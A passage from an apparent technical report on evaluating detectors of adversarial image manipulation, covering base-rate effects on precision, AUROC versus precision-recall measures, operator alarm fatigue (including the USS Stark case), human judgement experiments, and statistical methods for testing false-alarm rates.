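The single detector and the original ensemble each made 106 errors, but the ensemble's false-positive rate was 9.4 times as high, so its precision falls to 13% when only 1% of images are generated. The refitted ensemble had the best accuracy and AUROC of the three, but its alarms would still be correct less often than the single detector's.

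These results compare settings more than detectors. All three detectors used a threshold of 0.5, and a higher threshold would have reduced the ensembles' false alarms but caused more misses. The 57% precision is also uncertain because it is based on only seven false alarms. The true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 1.4%, which puts precision between about 39% and 76%.

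Singh and colleagues also found that the real and generated faces had different JPEG compression, so a program could have separated them by reading the file headers alone. On a second collection of 80 screenshots, no detector did demonstrably better than chance. The error rates are therefore poor evidence of how well the detectors recognise generated images. The reversal still holds, because any two detectors with these error counts would switch ranks in the same way.

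### Why AUROC stays still

In *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, Devos, Meert and Davis (2022) changed the actual proportions of attacked and clean inputs in a test set, which few others have done. A tree ensemble classifies an input by adding up the outputs of many decision trees, each a branching series of simple tests. An input altered to fool the ensemble tends to end up at an unusual combination of branches, so their detector measures how far an input's combination is from any seen in training.

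One study varied the mixture from 500 normal and 500 altered inputs to 2,500 normal and 250 altered, on eight datasets and with three kinds of ensemble. AUROC was "relatively stable" throughout. The study did not report precision for these mixtures.

AUROC is the share of pairs, each made of one altered input and one clean input, that a detector ranks in the right order. Adding clean inputs of the same kind creates more pairs but doesn't change AUROC, apart from chance variation. Precision falls as clean inputs are added. At the cargo screener's rates of 90% detection and 5% false positives, it would be 95% for the first mixture, 64% for the last and 1.8% with 1,000 clean inputs per attack.

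AUROC's stability is therefore mathematically expected, and it does not show that the detector would work well at low attack rates. Every mixture drew on the same pool of normal examples, so the experiment did not test harder clean inputs, which could have changed AUROC as well.

### How common the mistake is

In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2022) checked 30 papers that apply machine learning to security problems for ten common faults, including the base-rate fallacy. The papers were published over ten years at the field's four leading conferences. Two reviewers read each paper, and a third helped settle disagreements.

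| Base-rate fallacy | Papers |
|---|---|
| Present | 3 |
| Present, but discussed by the paper's authors | 2 |
| Partly present | 7 |
| Not present | 16 |
| Unclear from the text | 2 |

In total, 12 of the 30 papers show at least some trace of it. The 10% that Arp and colleagues print beside their definition covers only the first row. They counted the choice of an unsuitable measure as a separate fault and found it, at least in part, in 16 papers. The proportions are rough because the sample is small and they picked it to cover a range of topics. They also gave authors the benefit of the doubt, so the counts are probably too low.

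They then wrote to 135 authors of the reviewed papers, and 49 replied. Of these, 77% agreed that the base-rate fallacy is frequent in security papers, and 46% thought it easy to avoid.

### The dispute over measures

Arp and colleagues recommend reporting precision, the detection rate (recall) and the precision-recall curve. They plot an artificial detector that catches 99% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. With 100 clean cases per attack, it raises 100 false alarms for every 99 true ones. Only the precision-recall curve shows this; the ROC curve looks excellent. Brabec and Machlica, who work on network security at Cisco, think the precision-recall curve is better when alarms go straight to a person with little time, such as a doctor or a security analyst. They also suggest plotting the adjusted precision against the base rate.

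In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott and colleagues object to a related habit, which is to compress the precision-recall curve into its area and then prefer that number to AUROC whenever attacks are rare. They show that the two areas differ mainly in how they weight false positives. Put the threshold at the score t of a randomly chosen manipulated input. Let F(t) be the false-positive rate there, and A(t) the share of all inputs that score higher. Then, averaging over manipulated inputs:

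AUROC = 1 − average of F(t)

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − b) × average of [F(t) / A(t)]

Few inputs raise an alarm at a high threshold, so A(t) is small, and dividing by it gives each false positive more weight. If a detector ranks a clean input just above a manipulated one, swapping the two raises AUROC by the same amount wherever the pair is in the ranking, but it raises the area under the precision-recall curve more when the pair is near the top.

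McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric should depend on which mistakes matter, not on how rare attacks are. If false alarms do serious harm, mistakes at the top of the ranking should count most, as they do in the area under the precision-recall curve. If missed attacks do serious harm, mistakes at the bottom matter more. Both cases occur in military use, where a false alarm can break off an engagement and a second look at an image might save a vehicle.

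They also prove that the precision-recall area can favour groups with a high base rate. When one group has far fewer positives than another and its scores are accurate probabilities, the single correction that raises the area most will almost certainly be in the other group. In one of their simulations, with positive rates of 5% and 1%, repeatedly choosing the model with the larger area made the detector worse for the 1% group. They had patients in mind, but the mathematics also applies to places. A developer who tuned a patch detector this way on images from a busy front and a quiet rear area might improve it at the front and neglect the rear, where most alarms are already false.

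This is a good argument against using the area to choose between models, but not against reporting precision. An operator works at one threshold, and the area under either curve averages over thresholds that nobody will use. Brabec and Machlica make this point about AUROC in network intrusion detection, where they consider only false-positive rates of at most 1 in 10,000 useful. The other 99.99% of the ROC curve's horizontal axis is then irrelevant, so a detector can have a larger total area and still perform worse in the useful range.

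They therefore suggest, as do Arp and colleagues, computing the area only over tolerable false-positive rates. A simpler option is to report the detection rate at one very low false-positive rate. Arp and colleagues give an example with three detectors that search program code for security flaws. Their AUROCs were 0.984, 0.986 and 0.982, which most readers would consider a tie. At a false-positive rate of 2.9%, they caught 82%, 96% and 89% of the flaws, respectively. The detector with the lowest AUROC thus had a detection rate more than seven percentage points higher than that of the first.

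Anyone with an estimate of b can turn this pair of rates into a precision. The difficulty is choosing the false-positive rate to fix. The 2.9% in this example would still overwhelm an operator with false alarms if attacks were rare, and the tolerable rate depends on the consequences of a false alarm. The pair also describes only the clean inputs in the test. Abbasi and colleagues recommend publishing the false-positive rate separately for each kind of clean case, at a threshold chosen without the test data. For a patch detector, that would mean one rate for plain vehicles and others for netted, caged or oddly painted ones. A user could then combine these rates to match the scenes a particular camera will face.

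## Field records of alarm systems and experiments on their operators

An alarm prevents a loss only if someone acts on it, which detection and false-positive rates don't measure. Axelsson guessed that a security officer who found two real intrusions among a hundred alarms would soon stop checking them. Older warning systems and a few experiments offer some evidence on whether people do this.

### The silenced alarm on the USS Stark

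On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the US frigate Stark, which was patrolling international waters in the Persian Gulf. Thirty-seven sailors died. The ship carried the SLQ-32, a receiver that picks up radar signals and compares them with a library of known radars. An Exocet switches on its own small radar for the last few miles of its flight. The SLQ-32 should have recognised that radar's signal, sounded an alarm and put a symbol on the operator's screen.

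According to a New York Times story that European Stars and Stripes (1987) reprinted that June, somebody had turned off the sound because the frequent beeps bothered him, and the operator was apparently not looking when the screen flashed its warning. *Operator Task Analysis of a Shipboard Electronic Warfare System* (Dyess, 1992), a thesis that draws on the congressional investigation, includes the operator's own explanation. The operator, one of the most experienced on the ship, said that too many signals were setting off the alarm and that dealing with them distracted him from analysing other signals.

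The Navy and the staff of the House Armed Services Committee held separate official inquiries, and the staff's findings appeared as *Report on the staff investigation into the Iraqi attack* (1987). *Stark Report*, a May 1988 article from the U.S. Naval Institute, treats the Navy's inquiry as more authoritative because the Navy cross-examined everyone involved, while the House staff interviewed only enlisted sailors. According to Dyess, the Navy concluded that the SLQ-32 had worked properly and that the operator missed the missile because the sound was off and he was distracted. The U.S. Navy (2018) released its investigation under freedom-of-information law with many of the findings and most of the opinions redacted. The readable text never mentions the audible alarm.

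Silencing the alarm may have made no difference, because the receiver may never have recognised the missiles. Neither of the two SLQ-32 operators saw a missile warning on the screen, and the Naval Institute article raises the possibility that the receiver's library was faulty or out of date. According to the crew's account in *Electronic Warfare* (1993), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, the receiver detected the Mirage but did not identify the Exocets. Sailors who had missed a warning would have had reason to blame the receiver, but the Navy also had a motive to blame the sailors, since it had bought hundreds of these receivers and had not told the Defense Department about their many faults.

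There is therefore good evidence that an experienced operator silenced an alarm because it went off too often, but much weaker evidence that silencing it led to deaths. Dyess estimated that even a working alarm would have given the crew less than a minute's warning. The ship's main countermeasure was chaff, clouds of material that mislead a missile's radar, and the Navy found that a sailor needed about 45 seconds just to arm the launchers.

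The crew also had earlier warnings. The times and distances below come from the Navy's investigation.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:03 | The Mirage is 43 nautical miles away. A radar operator asks to send it a standard warning, and the officer in charge tells him to wait. |
| 21:05 | The Mirage turns towards the ship at about 32 nautical miles. Nobody in the control room notices. |
| 21:07 | The Mirage fires the first missile. A lookout sees a bright light and takes it for something on the surface. |
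| 21:08 | The Mirage fires the second missile. The ship sends its first radio warning, and a sailor leaves to arm the chaff launchers. |
| 21:09 | Both missiles hit, 20 to 30 seconds apart. |

The SLQ-32 operator had also reported that the Mirage's radar had locked on to the ship, but the officer in charge gave little or no credence to the idea of an attack. When the attack began, the weapons control officer's seat was empty and the technician responsible for the ship's anti-missile gun had gone to the toilet.

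### A low base rate and a cheap response

The officers had a statistical reason for their calm. According to the Naval Institute article, Iraqi aircraft had flown 330 missions of this kind in the previous nine months and struck 40 ships, but neither Iraq nor Iran had attacked an American warship. Crews of US surveillance aircraft even labelled the Iraqi planes "strike support" instead of "hostile". If every one of those missions counts as an alarm, along with the one that hit the Stark, the precision for an attack on an American warship is 1 in 331, or 0.3%. (The figure for aircraft that came close to an American ship would be higher, since many of the missions presumably went nowhere near one.)

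An officer who expected the Mirage to fly past was therefore judging the odds sensibly, but he was wrong to conclude that an unlikely attack needed no response. By the cost rule, responding to an alarm with 0.3% precision is worthwhile if a correct response prevents more than 330 times the loss that a needless one causes. The attack on the Stark killed 37 people and caused damage that the Navy first estimated at about $142 million.

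The destroyer Coontz had faced the same situation three days earlier, when an Iraqi Mirage came within 39 miles. Its crew asked the pilot to identify himself, turned the ship so that they could aim its weapons at the plane, put a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff. The plane never turned towards the ship. This would count as a false alarm, but the response took a few minutes and would have given the crew a much better chance against a real attack.

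A more drastic response can be worse than none. The year after the attack on the Stark, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Gulf. Dyess notes that someone in its control room had misidentified the plane as an Iranian F-14 fighter. Crews in these waters could reasonably radio every approaching aircraft, however low the precision, but not fire on each one.

The SLQ-32 differs from an attack detector for images in three ways. Many of the signals that annoyed the Stark's operator may have come from real radars that posed no threat, so the alarm could have been technically correct but useless. The ship also had independent ways to check a warning, including its own search radar, reports from a surveillance aircraft and the radio, while a drone crew may have only the image that set off the alarm. Finally, a ship's crew soon learns of a missile that its system missed,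 but a drone crew might never learn that a patch had hidden a tank from its software. The drone crew would therefore see the detector's false alarms but few of its misses.

Both kinds of system can be tested in conditions that are too easy, a receiver in quiet surroundings and a patch detector on clean images. In early trials of the SLQ-32 receiver, the Navy crowded the airwaves with friendly ships, aircraft and simulated threats, and the receiver performed poorly. In 1992 the Navy tested it with a single ship and judged it effective. GAO objected that this test did not approximate combat. The details of the receiver's faults are classified, so it is not known whether they included false alarms.

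### Other silenced alarms

Cazares presents the Stark as one of three cases in which people disabled a warning system. In 1987 an Amtrak collision near Baltimore killed 15 people, according to Cazares. Investigators found that someone had wrapped tape around an alarm whistle in the cab. In 2006 controllers at Los Angeles International Airport turned off the sound on a radar warning system after it gave a false alarm. Two days later, a turboprop taking off narrowly missed a regional jet.

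Only the Los Angeles case clearly involves a false alarm. Train crews muffled the whistle because they found the sound annoying, and they might have done so even if every alarm had been true. The Los Angeles controllers seem to have acted after a single false alarm, so their decision is weak evidence of how low precision must fall before people give up on an alarm.

All three cases came to public notice because an accident or near miss followed. Operators may often silence alarms without consequence, or tolerate many false ones, and neither would make the news. Cazares gives no count of true and false alarms for any of the three systems. The cases show that trained people disable alarms, but not how often they do so or how precise the alarms are when they do.

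### Slower answers and ignored alarms

Experiments can set the precision of an alarm and measure how people respond. According to Cazares, a 1995 experiment by Getty, Swets and colleagues found that operators who lose faith in a system respond more slowly, and another that year by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton found that they may ignore alarms altogether. The drone crew in the earlier example have each vehicle in view for six seconds, so if distrust delayed their response by three seconds, they would lose half of that time.

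Bliss and colleagues asked whether people match their response rate to an alarm's reliability, which psychologists call probability matching. Someone whose alarms are true 60% of the time would answer about 60% of them. The drone's detector raised 3,656 alarms, of which 57 were true. A crew that matched perfectly would answer only 57 alarms, and if it chose them at random, about one of those would be true. The detector alone catches 95% of manipulated images, but the detector and crew together would catch about 1.5% of them. If all the true alarms concern one vehicle, however, the crew has 57 chances to respond to it and a 59% probability of doing so at least once.

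Matching is a poor policy under the cost rule because if one alarm is worth answering, so is every other alarm like it, at least until the crew runs out of time. In the inspection game, the defender had a reason to answer only some alarms, but the best share to answer depended on the opponent's potential gains and losses, not on the alarm's precision.

### Missing what is rare

People may also come to overlook real threats even while looking for them. *Characterizing Human Performance* (2021), a Sandia National Laboratories talk on physical security systems, reports that analysts who face many false alarms develop a "no threat" bias. The researchers see this in the laboratory, but they say that applied studies are uncommon outside airport screening. They also acknowledge shortcomings in their own second experiment, which they had tried to make realistic. False alarms plausibly bias working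 analysts in the same direction, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

Part of this bias may be reasonable. Suppose that an observer looks at an image and forms an impression, which has a likelihood ratio just as a detector's alarm does. With C for the cost of a needless response and L for the saving from a correct one, acting on the impression is worthwhile only if

likelihood ratio > (C / L) × (1 − b) / b

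The last term is the number of clean images for each manipulated one. If L is 100 times C and half the images are manipulated, the ratio has to exceed only 0.01, so the observer should act on almost any suspicion. If instead one image in 1,000 is manipulated, the ratio has to exceed about 10. An observer who follows this rule will miss more manipulated images when they are rare, even if the observer's eyesight and attention stay the same. Boredom and fatigue could cause further misses that the rule does not justify.

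Reducing false alarms also gives operators less practice in responding to alarms. The Sandia researchers point out that analysts who hear alarms only for actual attacks may never hear one. A drone crew with a nearly perfect detector could patrol for months without an alarm and then have six seconds to respond to its first. That is still better than an alarm every ten seconds, but the crew would need to practice some other way.

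### Base-rate neglect among professional hackers

An operator who has seen many false alarms may trust the next alarm too little. Base-rate neglect, another name for the base-rate fallacy, leads to the opposite error of trusting an alarm too much. Bhat, Gutzwiller and colleagues tried to use this tendency against intruders in a 2026 study for a US intelligence research programme, *Exploiting Base Rate Neglect to Disrupt and Distract Cyber Attackers*. They recruited 33 skilled hackers, all men, including professional red-teamers (people organisations hire to attack their systems), and paid them $150 an hour.

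Participants each spent two one-hour sessions breaking into a simulated company network to steal particular files. They could see two servers, both recently updated and both exploitable. The vulnerable software on one was recent and fitted the rest of the system, while the other ran something they would hardly expect on an up-to-date Windows server, such as a version of Spring with a flaw dating from 2014. Bhat and colleagues reasoned that an attacker who paid attention to base rates would recognise the odd server as a lure. Both servers always held about 100 irrelevant files. In one session, the odd server also held about 20 bait files that resembled the target.

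In the table, r measures effect size, with 0.1 usually considered small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the bait had no effect.

| Outcome | Without bait | With bait | r | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bait files stolen (median) | 0 | 1 | 0.45 | below 0.001 |
| Interactions with the odd server (median) | 40 | 104 | 0.27 | 0.032 |
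| Irrelevant files stolen (mean) | 0.45 | 1.12 | 0.26 | 0.032 |
| Time spent exploiting the odd server (median) | 8.86 | 13.59 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Share of target files stolen | not given | not given | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The largest effect, on the theft of bait files, means little because the session without bait had none to steal. The rise in interactions is more interesting, but neither it nor the rise in irrelevant files would remain significant after a standard correction for testing five outcomes. The number of irrelevant files also depended on which session came first. The bait did not measurably reduce the theft of real target files.

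The experiment is also weak evidence of base-rate neglect. The odd server was present in both sessions, so the comparison tests the effect of bait rather than base-rate neglect. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that the extra files may explain part of the effect. In a later survey, 23 of the participants estimated how many of 1,000 up-to-date Windows servers would run each program. The median guesses were 20 for one of the odd programs and 50 for the other, so most of them knew that such software was rare there. But they could see that it was present, and its rarity was no reason to doubt that the weakness would work. The relevant base rate is how often such a server turns out to be a trap, which the survey did not cover.

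Participants averaged 78 out of 100 on a written test of base-rate reasoning, but their scores did not predict how much the bait affected them. With 33 people and a four-question test, the study could have detected only a strong relationship. Still, it would be unwise to assume that operators who can solve the disease problem on paper will judge a live alarm correctly.

### Whether people can confirm an alarm by looking

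A crew warned about an image will naturally look at it. In *Hide and Seek*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) tested how well people can tell manipulated images from clean ones by eye. They applied 20 published attacks to six standard image collections and sent 20-item questionnaires to senior and graduate computer science students at three institutions. They received 1,526 responses, with about 30,000 judgements.

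The students worked under three conditions. Some saw each image beside the clean original and judged whether the two looked identical. Others saw three clean images from the same collection and then judged whether new images were suspicious. The rest judged images without any others for comparison. The likelihood ratios and precisions in the table are calculated from the published rates.

| What the students could compare with | Manipulated images flagged | Clean images flagged | Likelihood ratio | Precision at 1 in 100 | At 1 in 1,000 |
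|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clean original | 75.9% | 5.2% | 14.5 | 13% | 1.4% |
| Three clean images of the same kind | 62.2% | 12.5% | 5.0 | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| Nothing | 67.9% | 23.7% | 2.9 | 2.8% | 0.3% |

Students with nothing for comparison caught slightly more manipulated images than students with three clean examples, but they also flagged nearly twice as many clean images, so an image they flagged was less likely to be manipulated. Liu and colleagues take the higher detection rate as evidence against the idea that attacks easily escape people who don't know the data. But the students without examples had in effect lowered their threshold for flagging an image, and they were also worse at telling manipulated images from clean ones.

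A person in either of the last two rows is a much weaker stand-alone detector than the robot probe, whose alarms had likelihood ratios of about 70 to 210 for the patches it had been trained on or similar ones. When one image in 1,000 is manipulated and L is 100 times C, a suspicion needs a likelihood ratio of 10 to justify a response. An average suspicion from these students would meet that threshold only if they had the original image beside them. A drone crew rarely has the original, although an earlier photograph of the same road could serve a similar purpose.

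Detection rates varied widely between attacks. Students flagged about nine in ten images with local patches under every condition, but these were mostly conspicuous squares, watermarks and stickers. Small patches were harder to spot in larger images, and a patch on a vehicle seen from the air may fill a very small part of the picture. Changes to the look of a whole image were more deceptive. Students noticed an Instagram-style photo filter 98.6% of the time when the original was shown beside it, but only 33% to 39% of the time without the original.

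The false-alarm rate depended heavily on the kind of clean image. In the collection of ordinary photographs, students wrongly flagged fewer than 5.5% of clean images under every condition. Another collection showed handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, which are hard negatives for people because they look odd even when nobody has tampered with them. Students wrongly flagged 48.8% of these when they had no examples to compare and 30.3% when they did, which suggests that even three examples of normal images help a good deal. A crew that had seen many caged and netted tanks would probably be less inclined to suspect the next one.

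Students judged the images quickly. When given three examples, the median student took 66 seconds to judge 20 images, or about 3.3 seconds each. At that pace, one person could look at all 3,656 of the drone detector's alarms from the ten-hour flight in about three hours and 20 minutes. Erbacher allowed five minutes per alarm when estimating staffing, but those alarms came from network traffic, which is harder to take in at a glance.

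That speed helps only if people actually examine the images. Liu and colleagues first tried the side-by-side test with paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk who had approval ratings above 95%. Across 200 questionnaires, the workers called about half of the pairs different, whether the two images were identical or completely unlike. Their judgements had a likelihood ratio of 1, so they carried no information, and the researchers abandoned the attempt. An operator who clicks through alarms out of habit would also provide no information.

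These rates may not hold for a crew checking alarms. In the side-by-side test, nine pairs in ten contained a manipulated image, so students had good reason to expect one. If Sandia's "no threat" bias applies, the same students would flag fewer images, both manipulated and clean, when nearly all were clean. Liu and colleagues drew their clean images from whole collections, whereas a crew would see only the clean images that had already fooled a detector. Those are likely to look stranger than average, so people would probably suspect more of them, which would limit how much a human check can add after the detector.

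The students' task may also have been harder than a crew's. They had to decide whether someone had manipulated the image, while a crew mostly needs to know what is in it. Humphreys's remark that a person can easily recognise a Russian truck despite its zebra stripes suggests that identifying the object is often easier. An alarm is useful if it makes someone look and see a truck that the software missed, even if they can't tell that the paint was meant to deceive. Looking helps less against a good decoy, which is built to resemble the real thing, and doesn't help against a false satellite position, which a crew can't see.

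## Estimating false alarms in operation

How a crew responds to an alarm depends partly on how many false alarms it has already heard, so a unit needs a forecast of false alarms before a detector arrives. The forecast comes almost entirely from tests on clean inputs. Most of the image detector tests described earlier used too few clean inputs to support a forecast, but the statistics are well established for other kinds of alarm.

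### Decisions before the test

*False Alarm Testing for Radiation Detection Systems*, by Leber and Pibida of the US standards institute NIST (2020), sets out a method for testing instruments that screen vehicles, cargo and people for radioactive material. In their account, a testable requirement specifies a maximum false-alarm rate and a level of confidence, such as "no more than one false alarm in 1,000 encounters, with 95% confidence". These determine how many trials the test needs and how many alarms it allows, and both numbers must stay fixed once the test has begun.

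The tester should also fix the detector's threshold beforehand, using separate data. Otherwise a good result may be luck. Suppose a developer tries 20 unrelated detectors on 1,000 clean images each, and every detector has an actual false-positive rate of 0.3%. Each detector has about a 5% chance of raising no alarms, so there is a 64% chance that at least one will look perfect. Choosing the best of 20 thresholds for a single detector carries a similar risk, though a smaller one because the results are related.

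The tester then has to decide what to count. Some radiation detectors have an occupancy sensor, which registers when a vehicle or person enters the detection zone. This lets the tester count the encounters that raised no alarm and calculate a false-positive rate. The vehicle searching a road for buried bombs has no natural count of the times it correctly raised no alarm. In such cases, the tester counts false alarms per unit of time, area or distance, and Cazares advises choosing whichever of these matters most to the mission.

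Hours are the better unit for planning a drone crew's workload. Kilometres of new ground may be better for judging how thorough a test was, because a drone that circles one village for ten hours logs a lot of time without alarms but sees nothing new. With either unit, the tester needs a rule for merging alarms. If the detector flags the same lorry in 60 consecutive images, the crew will probably check it once, so the test should count one false alarm.

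Before any merging, the two kinds of rate are linked by the number of images the detector examines:

false alarms per hour = F × clean images per hour

Leber and Pibida suggest starting from the number of false alarms a user could handle in an eight-hour shift. Suppose a drone crew could handle three. The detector on the camera in the earlier example examines 36,000 images an hour, or 288,000 a shift, so it could wrongly flag only one clean image in 96,000. Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 would give the crew about 29 false alarms a shift.

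### The rule of three

Suppose a tester shows the detector n independent clean inputs and none raises an alarm. The natural estimate of the false-positive rate is zero, but a detector with a small positive rate could easily have produced the same result. If the true rate is F, the probability of n silences in a row is (1 − F)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of F at which this probability falls to 5%:

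(1 − F)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − F) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When F is small, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F, so

F ≈ 3 / n

With any rate above 3/n, a completely silent test would happen less than 5% of the time.

The INRIA collection, which several patch-detection studies use, has 288 test images of people. If a detector raised no alarms on them, a tester could conclude only that its false-positive rate is probably below about 1%. The SpaNN team used 66 clean INRIA images, and with no alarms on those, the limit would be about 4.4%. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, a tester needs 2,995 clean inputs without an alarm. A rate below 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000, and the drone crew's 1 in 96,000 requires about 288,000.

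A test that allows no false alarms needs the fewest inputs, but it fails many good detectors. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 1 in 2,000, half the limit of 1 in 1,000, has only a 22% chance of raising no alarms on 2,995 clean inputs. Such a detector is more likely to pass a longer test that allows a few alarms. The numbers of inputs in the table come from Leber and Pibida, and the chances of passing follow from the same model.

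| False alarms seen | 95% upper bound on F | Clean inputs needed to show F is below 1 in 1,000 | Chance of passing if F is 1 in 2,000 | Chance of passing if F is 1 in 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 2,995 | 22% | 55% |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 4,742 | 31% | 75% |
| 3 | 7.8 / n | 7,752 | 46% | 93% |
| 10 | 17.0 / n | 16,959 | 77% | over 99% |

The second column extends the rule of three to tests in which some alarms occur. It uses the exact, or Clopper-Pearson, method, which finds the value of F at which the probability of seeing the observed number of alarms or fewer is 5%. One false alarm on 66 clean images, for example, gives an estimate of 1.5% and an upper bound of about 7%. A two-sided 95% interval puts 2.5% of the probability at each end. For three false alarms in 10,000 clean inputs, it runs from about 0.6 to 8.8 in 10,000.

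The tester has to choose a row before starting. Suppose a supplier plans a test that allows no false alarms and, each time the detector fails, argues for extending the test to the size that allows one more, up to three. A detector exactly at the limit then has about an 11% chance of passing at some stage, instead of the stated 5%.

The same reasoning applies to hourly rates. If false alarms arrive independently at an average rate of λ an hour, the probability of none in T hours is e^(−λT), and setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of λ ≈ 3/T. Eight hours without a false alarm would therefore be just enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the detector meets the drone crew's limit of three false alarms in eight hours.

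Intuition is a poor guide to how long such tests should be. Leber and Pibida consider a limit of one false alarm in ten hours and a 24-hour test that allows one alarm. A detector at the limit would pass this test 31% of the time, even though it would average 2.4 alarms a day. The test has to last 48 hours to bring that chance below 5%.

### Why 30,000 frames may be worth 200

All these figures assume independent inputs. The assumption is reasonable for radiation detectors to the extent that their false alarms come from the randomness of radioactive decay. Consecutive video frames, however, show nearly the same scene, so a detector that passes one frame will probably pass the next.

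Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size. Suppose a test consists of clips of m frames each, and ρ is the average correlation between the detector's decisions on two frames of the same clip. It is 0 if the decisions are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. Each frame then shares part of its variation with m − 1 others, which multiplies the variance of the measured rate by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. So

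effective sample size = total frames / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

With 100 clips of 300 frames each and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 299 × 0.5 = 150.5, so the 30,000 frames are equivalent to about 200 independent images. If no frame raised an alarm, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate is about 1.5%, or 150 times the 1 in 10,000 calculated from the raw frame count.

Longer clips barely help. The table keeps the correlation at 0.5 and varies the way the tester collects the frames.

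| Clips | Frames per clip | Total frames | Effective sample size | Upper bound if no alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 30,000 | 199 | 1.5% |
| 100 | 3,000 | 300,000 | 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 30,000 | 1,935 | 0.15% |
| 15,050 | 300 | 4,515,000 | 30,000 | 0.01% |

At the drone camera's ten images a second, the last row is about 125 hours of video from some 15,000 different scenes. In reality, the correlation between frames would probably fall as they got further apart, so very long clips would provide somewhat more information than this. Clips from one flight also resemble each other, as do flights over one training range, so a careful tester would apply the same correction at those levels.

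A tester who sees no alarms can't measure how strongly alarms cluster. The correlation of the raw scores gives some idea, but scores can vary widely from frame to frame even when the few that cross the threshold all come from one odd vehicle. The cautious choice is to set ρ to 1, which counts each clip once. If some alarms do occur, the tester can estimate the uncertainty with a cluster bootstrap, repeatedly drawing whole clips at random, with replacement, and recalculating the rate. This preserves the resemblance between neighbouring frames, but it is unreliable when only two or three clips contain alarms.

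Eight hours without a false alarm on a single flight is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate. The formula for hours assumes that a false alarm is equally likely at any moment, but a drone may raise dozens while flying over a village that happens to trigger them.

Simulation could provide varied clean images cheaply. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends it for conditions that are too dangerous or too numerous for live tests. But the guidebook also notes that machine-learning models can be sensitive to image features that mean nothing to a person, and a simulator may leave those features out or get them wrong. Thirty thousand simulated images can therefore establish a low false-positive rate in the simulator, but real images are needed to determine whether the rate is the same outdoors.

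### Weighting by mission conditions

A mission rarely has the same mixture of scenes as the test. The remedy is to measure the false-positive rate separately for each set of conditions and weight it by how often the mission will meet them, as was done for ordinary and difficult clean cases in the experiments on hijacked software agents. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of clean images in desert and 5% in towns. If a tenth of the mission's images show towns, the average is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%. If half do, it is 2.55%. For the drone camera, these rates produce about 210 and 920 false alarms an hour, respectively, before merging. In the first mission, towns account for a tenth of the images but 85% of the false alarms, so a proportional error in the urban rate changes the total far more than the same proportional error in the desert rate.

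The shares have to be fractions of the images, not of the route's length. A planned route may cross towns for only a tenth of its length, but half of the images could be urban if the crew slows down or circles there.

Weighting by the mission's mix of scenes also shows where a test has too few images. Suppose a detector raises no alarm on 30,000 independent clean images, of which only 300 are urban. The rule of three puts the false-alarm rate below 1 in 10,000 for the test's own mix of images. For a mission that is half urban, the bound is about 0.5%, because the 300 urban images can only support a bound of 1% and urban scenes count for half. The non-urban half adds almost nothing to the bound, so a developer planning a test for that mission should collect more urban images.

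Choosing the conditions takes judgement. In work on cameras that help aircraft land, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to define the conditions under which a system should work. One uses facts about the aircraft and its surroundings, such as position, speed, weather and light. The other uses properties of the image, such as brightness, contrast and the objects in it. A unit can forecast the aircraft's conditions from a flight plan and a weather report. The image properties are probably closer to what sets off a detector, but harder to predict before take-off.

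Any list of test conditions will be incomplete. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews how inputs come to differ from those a developer collected. A model trained on daytime images may be used at night, rain or fog may be heavier than expected, or a worn camera mounting may vibrate. Some scenes, such as battlefields, are too dangerous or expensive to photograph in advance. Weighting cannot correct for untested conditions because no false-alarm rate has been measured for them. A unit can at least record how much of each flight falls outside the tested conditions and treat the forecast as covering only the rest.

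Familiar conditions do not guarantee good performance. Dario and colleagues note that a model may perform well on some inputs unlike its training data and fail on others that resemble it.

### Detection, and precision at several base rates

Measuring the detection rate requires manipulated inputs, which could take years to turn up naturally. Testers should therefore stage many attacks and then, as Cazares recommends, calculate precision using a realistic base rate.

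A few hundred independent attacks are usually enough to estimate the detection rate. If a detector catches 180 of 200 attacks, or 90%, the exact 95% interval for its detection rate runs from about 85% to 94%. With a false-positive rate of 0.59% and a base rate of 1 in 1,000, precision is 12.6% at the low end of that interval and 13.8% at the high end. If the false-positive rate is 2.55% instead, the same detector's precision falls to 3.4%. Most of a testing budget should therefore go on clean inputs, although the 200 attacks need to include types the developer has never seen.

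The base rate is usually a guess. Cazares suggests historical records or intelligence tips as a rough guide, and warns that the rate can vary with time and place. Because there is little evidence on actual attacks outside satellite navigation, a tester should report precision across a range of base rates. The table reports it this way for the two missions above, with D at 90%. The last two columns give alarms per hour for the mission that is one-tenth urban.

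| Base rate | Precision, one-tenth urban | Precision, half urban | True alarms per hour | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 61% | 26% | 324 | 210 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 13% | 3.4% | 32 | 212 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5% | 0.35% | 3 | 212 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.15% | 0.04% | 0.3 | 212 |

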